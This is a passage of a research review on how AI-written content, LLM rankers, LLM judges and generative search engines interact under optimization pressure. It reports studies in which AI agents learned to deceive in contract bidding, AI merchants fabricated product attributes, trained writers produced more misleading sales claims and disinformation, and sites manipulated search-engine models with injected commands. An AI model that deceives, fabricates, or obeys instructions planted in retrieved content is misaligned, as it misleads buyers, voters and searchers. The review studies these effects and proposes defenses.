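In that test, training moved Mistral from losing 0.363 of the possible places to gaining 0.266. But a larger, 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma gained 0.296 without this training and scored 0.94 for faithfulness. All the trained models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how much the training would help a model that already writes well.

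### Writing for generative engines

Publishers can try to influence which pages a generative engine retrieves, or how its language model uses them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) traces research on the second approach to *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), which tested edits such as adding statistics, quotations or a more authoritative tone. *GEO* reported that some of these edits made pages more visible, measured mainly by how much of the answer was about the page.

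*Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger gains from repeated rewriting. It introduced CC-GSEO-Bench, a collection of more than 1,000 articles and 5,000 related questions. Over ten rounds, a language model scores the answers that an article leads to, diagnoses weaknesses and edits the article. The system then picks the best version. The average score for how far an article dominated the answer rose from 4.88 to 8.82, compared with 6.02 for the best single edit, adding quotations.

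These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1-mini did every job, including rewriting the articles and judging the results. The system also optimized the same scores that the final evaluation used, so there was no separate measure of the goal, unlike in the reward-model experiments with a "gold" model. Even on these scores, improvement leveled off or reversed after about five rounds. The instruction for adding quotations allowed invented ones, so an article could score better while becoming less trustworthy.

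Puerto and colleagues tested nine editing methods on six kinds of content, from retail products to news, and excluded manipulative attacks. They measured how many places earlier the engine cited the edited page. Only three of the 54 combinations gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini as the engine, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest of these gains, 0.36 of a place, came from putting a structured summary at the top of a retail listing.

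Moving a retail listing to the top of the material the engine reads gained it 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as rewriting it for the language model. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search optimization, which affects where a listing appears in that material, still matters more than such rewriting.

They explain the conflict with Aggarwal and colleagues by the choice of measure, since an engine can write more about a page without citing it earlier. In their own experiments, GPT-4o-mini did all the editing, following fixed instructions with no feedback from the rankings. In Bagga and colleagues' experiments, the same model lowered the listings it was told to raise, while GPT-5 raised them, and revising the instructions in light of the results usually helped. The negative result is therefore good evidence that fixed stylistic recipes fail, but weaker evidence that a capable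 writer that learns from feedback would fail.

Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of ten competing publishers used the same method. The average gain among publishers using it shrank as more joined and approached zero when all ten did. Much of this is arithmetic, because a page can only move up if others move down. If one page in ten rises by 0.36 of a place, the other nine together fall by the same amount, and if all ten use the method, their average place cannot improve. Readers may still benefit. For example, if every toaster seller adds the slot width to its listing, the listings become more useful even though the sellers' average place stays the same.

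### Rankers that favor machine-written text

Search researchers use the term "source bias" for a ranker's tendency to place machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 neural rankers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions. The five rankers trained mainly on examples that people had labeled as relevant all favored machine-written text on every dataset. The other eight gave mixed results.

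To test whether the training was responsible, Huang and colleagues trained three of the other rankers on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries with labeled passages. They scored each ranker by subtracting the machine-written share of its top five places from the human-written share, giving higher places more weight. When tested on MS MARCO, one ranker's score fell from 0.384, a strong preference for human text, to −0.053 after the training. The other two also shifted toward machine-written text.

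Huang and colleagues trace this to a shortcut that rankers can learn. Passages that people label as relevant tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than other passages, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways. A ranker that learns to reward these features will also reward machine-written text.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, agree that training causes the preference but doubt that predictability explains it. When they measured predictability with the rankers' own internal representations, it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues also found only tiny correlations between predictability and ranking scores, at most 0.033 in size, so other features of style probably matter more. The preference was especially strong in rankers that Xion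 and Nejdl trained on machine-written passages. Older rankers that match words show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

A publisher can benefit from source bias without trying to game the ranking. For example, a page may rank higher after a publisher asks a chatbot to tidy it up, even though the edit adds no new information.

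### Judges and their own writing

Language models that judge text often favor their own output, but this preference can be hard to distinguish from a correct judgment because a strong model may write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of those answers.

A judge's mistakes can also look like self-preference. A judge that cannot answer a question may pick the wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by checking how the judge votes when another model's answer replaces its own. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

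Hiring is a practical case, because applicants use language models to write and employers use them to screen. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Models wrote new summaries from the rest of each résumé, then each model was asked to choose between its own summary and the human one.

After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found a self-preference of 67 to 82% in the larger models. This figure is the model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own summary 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, résumés with a summary written by the screening model were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries.

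Much of this may be a preference for machine-written text in general. When both summaries came from language models, the results were weaker and mixed, and GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 61% by telling it to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30%. Replacing the small models with coin flips would have reduced it to 41%, so the second result is less impressive than it looks.

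### When every applicant uses AI

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who all use AI but choose different models. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models also scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When the evaluators saw only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those written by Llama-3.1-8B, which runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The evaluators' preference for their own letters then ranged from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

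Small differences can still change who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues simulated a contest in which the 25 stronger candidates for a job used one model and the 25 weaker ones used another. Even when everyone used the same model, about two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25, because adding letters reshuffles candidates with similar scores. In the worst pairing, the difference in models pushed out another 1.8 on average. The candidates had not really applied for these jobs, and no human recruiter checked who was stronger.

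Style explained nearly all of the difference between writers. Evaluators most rewarded wording close to the job advertisement, then readability. GPT-4o-mini matched the advertisements most closely and so scored well on letters alone, even though it rewarded this match less than any other model did when acting as an evaluator. A writer can therefore do well without sharing the evaluator's preferences.

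The evaluators also largely agreed on which model had written the best letter for a candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. An applicant could therefore gain by using a generally favored model, even without knowing which model the employer uses. With the CV included, the correlation fell to 0.27, making this strategy much less reliable.

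## What happens to the whole pool of content when AI agents keep optimizing?

An applicant who uses a better language model than everyone else loses that advantage once everyone uses it, but the applications stay changed. The same is true of web pages. If their owners keep adjusting to whatever ranked highest last time, the whole pool of content can drift even if the ranker stays the same.

### Twenty rounds against a fixed ranker

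In the CHASE simulation, Gao and colleagues had creators copy the features of current winners and tracked the pool of content for 20 rounds. The simulation starts with documents that Puerto and colleagues collected in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. Each domain has 20 queries, with five to ten documents per query. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents, GPT-5.4-mini rewrites them and Claude Haiku 4.5 judges their quality. The models come from three different companies, so no model judges its own writing.

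Each round works as follows:

1. The ranker orders the documents for each query five times, starting from a different shuffled list each time, and the simulation averages the results.
2. A program measures 25 features of every document, such as word count, headings, citations and similarity to the query. A logistic regression then finds the five features that best separate the top 10% of documents from the rest.
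3. The top documents' average values for those five features become the target.
4. The rewriting model edits some of the other documents toward the target. A losing document has a 29% chance of an edit in each round, on average. The rewriting model has instructions to keep every factual claim and invent nothing.

At the start and after every five rounds, the judge scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and the document's quality is the average of these scores. Gao and colleagues then calculate alignment, the rank correlation between documents' closeness to the target and their quality.

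Suppose four toaster reviews have quality scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the better a review is, the closer it is to the winners' style. Alignment is then 1. If the worst review copies that style and becomes the closest of the four, alignment falls to −0.2, although no review's quality has changed.

| Domain | Alignment at start | Alignment at end | Quality at start | Quality at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
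| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in every domain, by 0.018 to 0.107 (0.068 on average), but stayed positive. Average quality across the domains fell only slightly, from 2.82 to 2.79. This is the kind of drift, among the three described earlier, in which a score stops distinguishing good items from bad while average quality holds.

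Alignment was low from the start. If closeness and quality were jointly normal, the closer of two random documents would be the better one 54% of the time at the average starting alignment, and 52% of the time by the end.

The decline was also uneven. About four-fifths of the average fall came in the first five rounds. In news, alignment was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, then dropped to 0.060 over the last five. In the other five domains, alignment was already below its starting level after 15 rounds.

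The average also hides a steady decline in books, where quality fell from each check to the next. Even at the start, a book description's closeness to the target barely predicted its quality, so there was no particular reason to expect edits toward the target to improve it.

Documents answering the same query hardly became more alike in meaning, and retail descriptions became slightly less alike, even though the H in CHASE stands for homogenization. There was a larger change in how easily the winners could be identified from the 25 features. In retail, bold text, readability and paragraph count were among the strongest predictors of a top rank by the last round.

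People who use a generative engine see its answers, not the documents behind them, so Gao and colleagues also had the ranking model write answers from the pool. By the end, the share of important aspects on a checklist that its answers covered had fallen by 14.6 percentage points for web questions. The corresponding measures in the other domains changed by 3.3 points or less.

### How far to trust the decline

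Repeatedly rewriting a document might weaken alignment whatever the target, so Gao and colleagues ran a control with randomly chosen targets in three domains. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debates and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the targets came from the winners. This supports the view that optimizing for the ranker causes most of the decline. But the debate result is weak evidence because alignment in that control started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

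In another control, the ranking continued but nobody rewrote the documents. Their similarity to one another necessarily stayed the same, so this control provides little evidence about alignment.

Three people also scored 60 of the documents. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the AI judge's and supported the direction of the quality trends. A judge that agrees only moderately with people adds noise, which may partly explain why alignment was so low throughout. Sixty documents across six domains and several rounds are too few to confirm a change of a tenth of a point in any one domain.

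A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked 3,472 rewrites for invented facts and lost evidence. It found invented facts in 3.4% and no problems in 93.0%, and the pass rate did not fall over time. But the check compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so a fact invented in round 3 counted as genuine in round 4. A document that never wins goes through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite has an independent 3.4% chance of adding an invented fact, about one in five such documents will end up with at least one.

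The simulated creators are short-sighted, and they get much clearer information about what wins than a real publisher would. The ranker never retrains, whereas a real search engine might adjust to the edits and either restore the alignment or set off another round of edits. The 25 features may also miss what the ranker rewards. Small changes to the setup can matter too. When Gao and colleagues gave every losing document in debates the same 30% chance of an edit, alignment fell from 0.050 to −0.049, so even the sign of the final alignment is uncertain.

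### Training a writer on what its audience prefers

In CHASE, the documents change but the rewriting model does not learn between rounds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the model that writes the text. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In every task, the models were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

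For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, each with a short biography, and each person chose the version they would buy, vote for or like. El and Zou trained the model on whichever version the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task. After training with text feedback, a model won between 50.5% and 57.5% of choices against its untrained version. They checked for harmful content with probes, which are yes-or-no questions that another model, GPT-4o, answers about each text. The results below are for text feedback.

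| Task and content | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misleading claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
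| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but relative changes can make small differences look large. Qwen's 39.6% increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024. Its social media disinformation rose more, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama started with far more disinformation on that task and ended with less.

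El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama but come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misleading claims by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

### What the probes count

The disinformation probe checks whether a text contains any number or quantitative claim that is not in its source. It caught a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from outside the source, and it would miss a false claim without numbers. The populism probe checks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which need not be false.

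El and Zou ran each probe three times and averaged the results. Qwen's social media disinformation rate was about three times as high after training in every run. Llama's increase in misleading sales pitches came entirely from one run, in which the rate rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. The other two runs gave 2.54% both before and after training.

People also labeled 20 examples for each probe, half of them harmful. The probes' results mostly matched these labels, although the probe for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten harmful examples. Ten harmless examples per probe are too few to measure false alarm rates as low as the ones that matter here. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches could account for Qwen's entire starting rate of 0.91%, but it would probably flag none of the ten.

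El and Zou repeated the training with a different simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading sales claims rose by 18.0%, populist language rose by 19.3%, unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, and election disinformation did not change. On social media, disinformation rose only for Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misleading claims are robust, while the others depend on the audience.

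### The test with real people

El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences by showing participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama and the other from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

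The result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00016), though the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging the same 49 products. The experiment tested whether the pitches appealed to people, so the result doesn't establish that people fell for deception. At a rate of 2.60%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misleading claim, so the extra appeal must have come mostly from something other than misleading claims.

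### Deception in other settings

Newer models can be far more deceptive in other settings. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, with GPT-4o as both the client and the auditor of each bid. The agents could revise their strategy after one round of bidding. GPT-5's win rate then rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements containing deception rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it to deceive.

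Guiding agents toward honesty also worked for winning bids in this experiment. When Ying and colleagues told agents to revise their strategies toward honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid. About 40% of its statements contained deception, compared with 82% without guidance. However, it made more deceptive claims in total, so whether it became more honest depends on the measure. The simulated bidders had no long-term reputation to lose.

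*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI merchants that could see rivals' listings but only some of a product's real attributes. Under competition, the merchants had fabrication rates of 63 to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. The rates fell sharply when fabrication reduced the merchants' sales and a reminder prompted them to consider why their rating had dropped.

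These rates are much higher than the 1 to 3% in El and Zou's sales task, partly because the experiments measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted any added attribute that the product did not have, and merchants who knew only part of the truth had gaps to fill. El and Zou checked whether a pitch was likely to count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reported unsupported claims in only 0.15% of messages from a model trained on both sales conversations and honesty rules, but the company that sells the agent ran this field trial, and it was not independently reviewed.

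### When every seller manipulates the same engine

A seller can also try to manipulate the language model behind a search engine directly, so that it promotes the seller's product and discredits competitors. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* demonstrated this on Bing and Perplexity and found that it can lead to a prisoner's dilemma. The two toaster sellers who each paid $200 for a rewrite were in that kind of dilemma, because each did better by paying, regardless of what the other did, but both ended up poorer. Manipulating the engine also benefits any one seller, but when all of them do it, searchers lose too because the answers get worse. If searchers then stop trusting the engine, sellers have fewer customers to compete for.

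Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this with two sellers who share a market. Suppose the market is worth $1,000 a month, and manipulation costs $100 and succeeds 60% of the time. If only one seller's attempt succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market worth only 40% of its normal value. One seller's expected monthly profit is then:

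| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller holds back | $500 | $200 |
| Seller manipulates | $700 | $292 |

Manipulating pays better in either column, so both sellers do it, and their combined profit falls from $1,000 to $584.

Sellers who compete month after month may still hold back from manipulating if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose that once one seller manipulates, both do so forever. The first to manipulate gains an extra $200 in the first month and loses $208 in every later month. Holding back is worthwhile if a dollar next month is worth at least 49 cents to the seller today.

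Hu found that a partial defense can make such restraint harder to sustain. If manipulation costs only $20 and always succeeds, sellers will hold back as long as they value next month's dollar at 60 cents or more. If the search engine reduces the success rate to 30%, they must value it at 73 cents or more. The defense makes manipulation less profitable, but it also makes retaliation less costly, since two sellers who both manipulate now get $453 each instead of $180.

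This model assumes that sellers can see when a rival has manipulated the engine, but real sellers mostly see only the resulting rankings. Hu expects this to make restraint harder. The fall to 40% of the market's value is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cautions that experiments with several manipulating sellers do not show what equilibrium the ordinary web would reach. It recommends testing each method with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of documents optimized.

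### Drift, deception and collective loss

These experiments gave mixed results on whether optimization makes content worse. Average quality hardly changed in CHASE, most kinds of harmful content became somewhat more common in El and Zou's experiment, and mutual manipulation made the search engine's answers worse for everyone. Much of the difference probably comes from what the optimizer could change. CHASE's rewriter adjusted five measured features at a time and had to keep the facts. El and Zou's models could learn anything that appealed to their audience, despite the instruction to be faithful. A seller who manipulates the engine directly doesn't need to appeal to readers.

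The experiments also differ on whether deception grows with repetition. Invented facts did not become more common in CHASE's later rewrites, whereas most of the deception rates El and Zou measured rose after a single round of training. In CHASE, an invention that helps a document win stays in that document, but the rewriter doesn't learn from it. El and Zou trained the writer on its winning texts, so if false claims helped it win, it would make more of them. But they didn't report whether the flagged texts won more often than the others. Llama's rate of social media disinformation also fell after training, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require invention.

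El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but each of their trained models competed against its untrained version. If every seller used the trained Llama, each would win half the time, as before training, and 2.60% of pitches would be misleading instead of 2.28%. That would be another prisoner's dilemma, with a much smaller loss than in Hu's example. By contrast, publishers' gains from Puerto and colleagues' ordinary edits shrank toward zero as more publishers made such edits, which by itself does not harm readers.

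None of these experiments combines writers that learn, rivals that adapt over many rounds, and a separate measure of what readers lose. CHASE runs for many rounds and measures readers' losses separately, but its writers do not learn. In El and Zou's experiment, the writers learn but their rivals do not adapt. In the simulated market of Guo and colleagues, only a tenth of the websites rewrote their profiles, and the rest never responded.

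## What can the designer of a ranking system do, and at what cost?

A designer can smooth the ranking or fit a rule that anticipates gaming, but both methods still rely on what agents show the ranker. A shop could also record what happens after customers buy a toaster, such as how often they return it, and use that information in later rankings. Guo and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind in their simulated market of a hundred websites.

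### A market that settles in a bad state

The simulation, called WildRegistry, replays 4,675 real search requests over 60 active days. Each request goes through the same steps:

1. A user agent, a language model acting for the searcher, reads the sites' short profiles and picks five sites.
2. Each chosen site's own AI agent searches its pages and returns documents.
3. Another model produces the answer, a ranked list of the documents it cites.

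At the end of each day, ten of the sites can revise their profiles. Each revision adds a sentence recommending the site for such searches, using up to eight terms from the site's own service records. The other ninety profiles never change.

Guo and colleagues score the quality of the user agent's choices out of 100, where 100 means the best possible sites in the best order. Rewriting lowered this score from 51.91 to 50.66, the 1.25-point fall reported earlier, while the adapting sites gained 48.6% more exposure. Quality fell most, by 2.66 points, for requests that none of the ten adapting sites could serve well.

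Neither the user agent nor the sites have the information to correct this. The user agent chooses before it sees any documents, so it can't check what a profile claims. A site sees only the requests it receives and what happens to its own documents. Suppose a site whose document has a relevance of 1 takes 0.2 of an answer's exposure from a site whose document has a relevance of 3. The searcher loses 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 in relevance, but the first site's records show only its 0.2 gain in exposure, so it has no reason to withdraw the claim that won it the place.

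The adapting sites also mostly stopped changing their profiles. They changed their terms at 38.9% of opportunities in the first third of the simulation, but at only 2.5% in the last 20 days. Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium, meaning that the sites had run out of changes to make with one method of rewriting. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because a site might still gain by using another method. Separately, sites that put explicit commands to the user agent in their profiles got 2.38 times as much exposure as they did by ordinary rewriting. A classifier that screened profiles at registration blocked those commands.

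### Delivery-Evidence Credit

The remedy has two parts, Credit and Withhold. In Credit, the platform looks for earlier requests with the same or a very similar need. If the answer to one of them cited a document whose title fits the current request, the platform adds a note to the profile of the site that the document came from. For example, the note might record that an earlier answer about fjord formation used Wikipedia's page on fjords. The note gives no score or recommendation.

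Withhold removes a site from the list for the current request if the site has revised its profile, the user agent has picked it at least twice for comparable requests, and no answer to a comparable request has ever cited it. The platform can then fill one free place with the next site in the ranking that has been cited before. For the request "fjord formation process", the user agent ranked WordHippo fourth, although answers had used none of its documents in four comparable cases. The platform replaced it with ScienceDirect, and the answer cited a relevant ScienceDirect article.

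| Policy over 60 days | Selection quality | Quality of cited documents | Adapting sites' exposure per 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
| Rewriting, no remedy | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Withhold only | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 |
| Credit only | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 |
| Both | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

With both parts of the remedy, selection quality was higher than it was without any profile rewriting, and the adapting sites kept 89.7% of their gain in exposure. Searchers would notice less of a difference, because the quality of the cited documents rose only 0.24 points above its level without rewriting. When Guo and colleagues had a language model judge written answers, the average correctness score was 4.571 with the remedy and 4.554 without it.

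The remedy also changed what sites wrote. Guo and colleagues call a claim unbacked if no earlier answer on that topic used the site's documents. By the end of the experiment, the share of unbacked claims was 43.8% lower than without the remedy. Credit brings a site more requests on topics where it has already delivered, so its records show more successes on those topics, which can fill the few terms its profile has room for. To test whether the profiles had improved, the researchers gave the user agent only the profiles, without notes or withholding. Selection quality was 2.47 points higher with profiles written under the remedy than with those written without it.

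An unbacked claim isn't necessarily false, because a site may have excellent pages on a subject that nobody has yet asked it about.

### Other uses of the same records

Guo and colleagues compared the remedy with several alternatives over 30 days.

| Policy over 30 days | Selection quality | Adapting sites' exposure per 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting | 52.61 | 4.17 |
| Rewriting, no remedy | 51.01 | 5.19 |
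| Show the user agent past service records | 46.12 | 4.64 |
| Rank sites by overall reputation | 41.95 | 2.48 |
| Reward verifiable content in profiles | 51.22 | 3.95 |
| Reject suspicious profiles | 50.43 | 5.92 |
| Delete typical optimization phrases | 50.40 | 6.27 |
| Delivery-Evidence Credit | 53.27 | 5.99 |

The phrase filter found its target phrases in seven of the profiles that never changed and in none of the adapting sites' profiles, so it hurt the wrong sites and the adapting sites gained exposure. A single reputation score did worst, probably because a site that is good on one subject may be useless on another. Scoring sites only on related requests raised quality to 49.17, which was still lower than with no remedy.

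Guo and colleagues took the last three alternatives in the table from earlier work on documents and kept the original rules and settings, so versions tuned for profiles might do better.

### What the welfare measure leaves out

Guo and colleagues combine the interests of searchers and adapting sites in one measure, Welfare Gain:

change in selection quality + λ × change in adapting sites' exposure.

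Both changes are relative to rewriting without a remedy. The weight λ is the quality searchers lost per unit of exposure the adapting sites gained, or 1.25/2.49 = 0.50. Over 60 days, the remedy scores 2.14 − 0.50 × 0.26 = 2.01.

This choice of λ gives the market without rewriting and the market with harmful rewriting the same score, zero, so the measure can compare remedies but can't show whether rewriting did more harm than good. It also leaves out the ninety sites that never adapted. The exposure in each answer adds up to 1, so any gain for the ten adapting sites is a loss for the others. Guo and colleagues point out that if they counted every site, total exposure would hardly vary, and the comparison would depend almost entirely on how searchers fare, where the remedy still ranks first.

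The measure doesn't count individual mistakes either. An audit found that 12.7% of the places Withhold took away belonged to sites with relevant material, compared with 36.8% of the places it let adapting sites keep. Withhold also ignores any site that has never revised its profile, so it misses sites that exaggerate from the start.

### Hiding the rule

Secrecy looks like a cheap defense, because agents can't aim at a rule they don't know. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that it can backfire when the rule already allows for gaming. They define the price of opacity as

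error when agents respond to their guess of the rule − error when they respond to the real rule.

In the training-course example, a cut-off of 0.7 made no mistakes, because qualified applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.7 knew how much coaching to buy. Suppose the course hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 0.6. Applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.6 pay to reach 0.6, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 buy nothing. The course rejects both groups, so a guess that is off by 0.1 leads to wrong decisions about 20% of applicants. If everyone guesses 0.75 instead, the only qualified applicants who give up are those who start below 0.55, so the course wrongly rejects 5% of applicants.

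Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a lender's rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants inferred the rule from past decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw few decisions, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, the lender turned down roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule. People who learn about lending from friends would therefore do worse if they have few connections. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair differences between groups.

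Secrecy can also reduce errors. Ghalme and colleagues constructed an artificial population in which secrecy reduced errors no matter how many decisions people saw. In Björkegren and colleagues' Kenyan experiment, the robust rule was more accurate when hidden than when disclosed. Payments rose smoothly with the score, so nobody missed a cut-off by guessing wrong, and participants had little time to work out the rule. The case for openness is strongest when a designer has raised a sharp cut-off and relies on honest people to reach it.

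### Rewarding variety

Recommenders usually add variety by reordering items after scoring them, which doesn't change the items that exist. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, instead train the recommender to maximize

accuracy on current items + λ × variety of the items after creators respond.

They represent items and users as arrows of length 1. A creator with item x tries to please the average of its potential users as the recommender represents them, v. Its best response is an arrow in the direction of

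v + 2αx,

where α is the cost of changing the item. If x and v are at right angles, the item turns 79 degrees toward v in one round when α is 0.1, but only 14 degrees when α is 2. Since the recommender controls how it represents users, it can pull creators in different directions. This is impossible for two items with exactly the same potential users, because v is then the same for both.

The main test used data on 1,520 restaurants and 236 Yelp users and simulated the restaurants' responses. When changes carried only a small penalty (α = 0.1), a recommender trained only for accuracy lost about 40% of the variety in its recommendations over ten rounds, and reordering them helped only slightly. The new method kept variety close to its original level with almost no loss of accuracy. It could also double variety, but it then lost about 13% of the best achievable accuracy.

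The designer has to keep making this tradeoff, because variety dropped immediately when Eilat and Rosenfeld switched the incentive off after five rounds. In a simpler artificial test, variety fell to zero when items were very easy to change. That is a concern for text that a language model can rewrite in seconds, but less of one for restaurants, which can't easily change their cuisine.

### Adding documents to the pool

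The fixed documents that Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz add to a search engine's collection work like a reserve price at an auction. A publisher must at least match them to win a topic. The search engine could get the same effect by announcing a minimum score.

Setting the minimum too high can leave some topics uncovered. Suppose two publishers each divide one unit of attention among five topics. With a minimum of one third, each can cover three topics, so together they can cover all five. With a slightly higher minimum, each can cover only two. Searchers then get fuller pages on four topics, but a filler document ranks first on the fifth.

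The search engine can add fewer documents by setting different minimums for different topics. In an example with four publishers and five topics, this reduces the number of added documents from three to one. However, the publishers may then keep editing in a cycle. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz proved that publishers settle under certain conditions when all topics share a single minimum. One condition is that a publisher choosing between equally profitable edits picks the one that leaves the worst-hit rival best off. Real publishers have no obvious reason to do that, and nobody has tested the method on them.

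### Paying creators

Generated answers can take visitors away from the pages they draw on. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, measured this with 50 people who each completed 24 searches on a mock search engine. They estimated that adding an AI summary reduced the chance of a searcher looking at the top ordinary result from 99% to 76%. The expected number of pages examined, out of ten, fell from 4.66 to 3.10, but recovered to 3.82 when the summary cited four pages. Everyone saw the three versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference.

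Fewer visits weaken the incentive to make good pages. Ignoring competition for rank, suppose a page of quality x costs x² to make and earns 0.99x from visits. The most profitable quality for its creator is then about 0.50. If the summary reduces earnings to 0.76x, the most profitable quality falls to 0.38. It would return to about 0.50 if the search engine paid the creator 0.23x.

Wu and colleagues proved that, if creators have the same costs, the search engine can usually pay the same rate per unit of quality at every rank except the last, which gets nothing. In simulations based on the click data, a summary without such incentives lowered the search engine's long-term profit in every setting tested. With payments and better-designed citations, profit was higher than before summaries in most settings, but not when the search engine earned little from each satisfied user.

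These schemes maximize the search engine's profit, so they pay creators only enough to keep users coming back. The model also equates a page's attractiveness with its quality, but in practice a creator might collect the payment by writing a more sensational headline.

### Disclosure and audits

A reader of a generated answer may not know that a company paid for the review behind a recommendation. The position paper *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* proposes that generative engines label answers that rely on sources with commercial ties. It also calls for a panel explaining why the engine chose its sources, and for a way to see alternative evidence. Outside auditors would send the same questions to several engines every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record which sources the answers cite. No experiment has shown that these proposals work.

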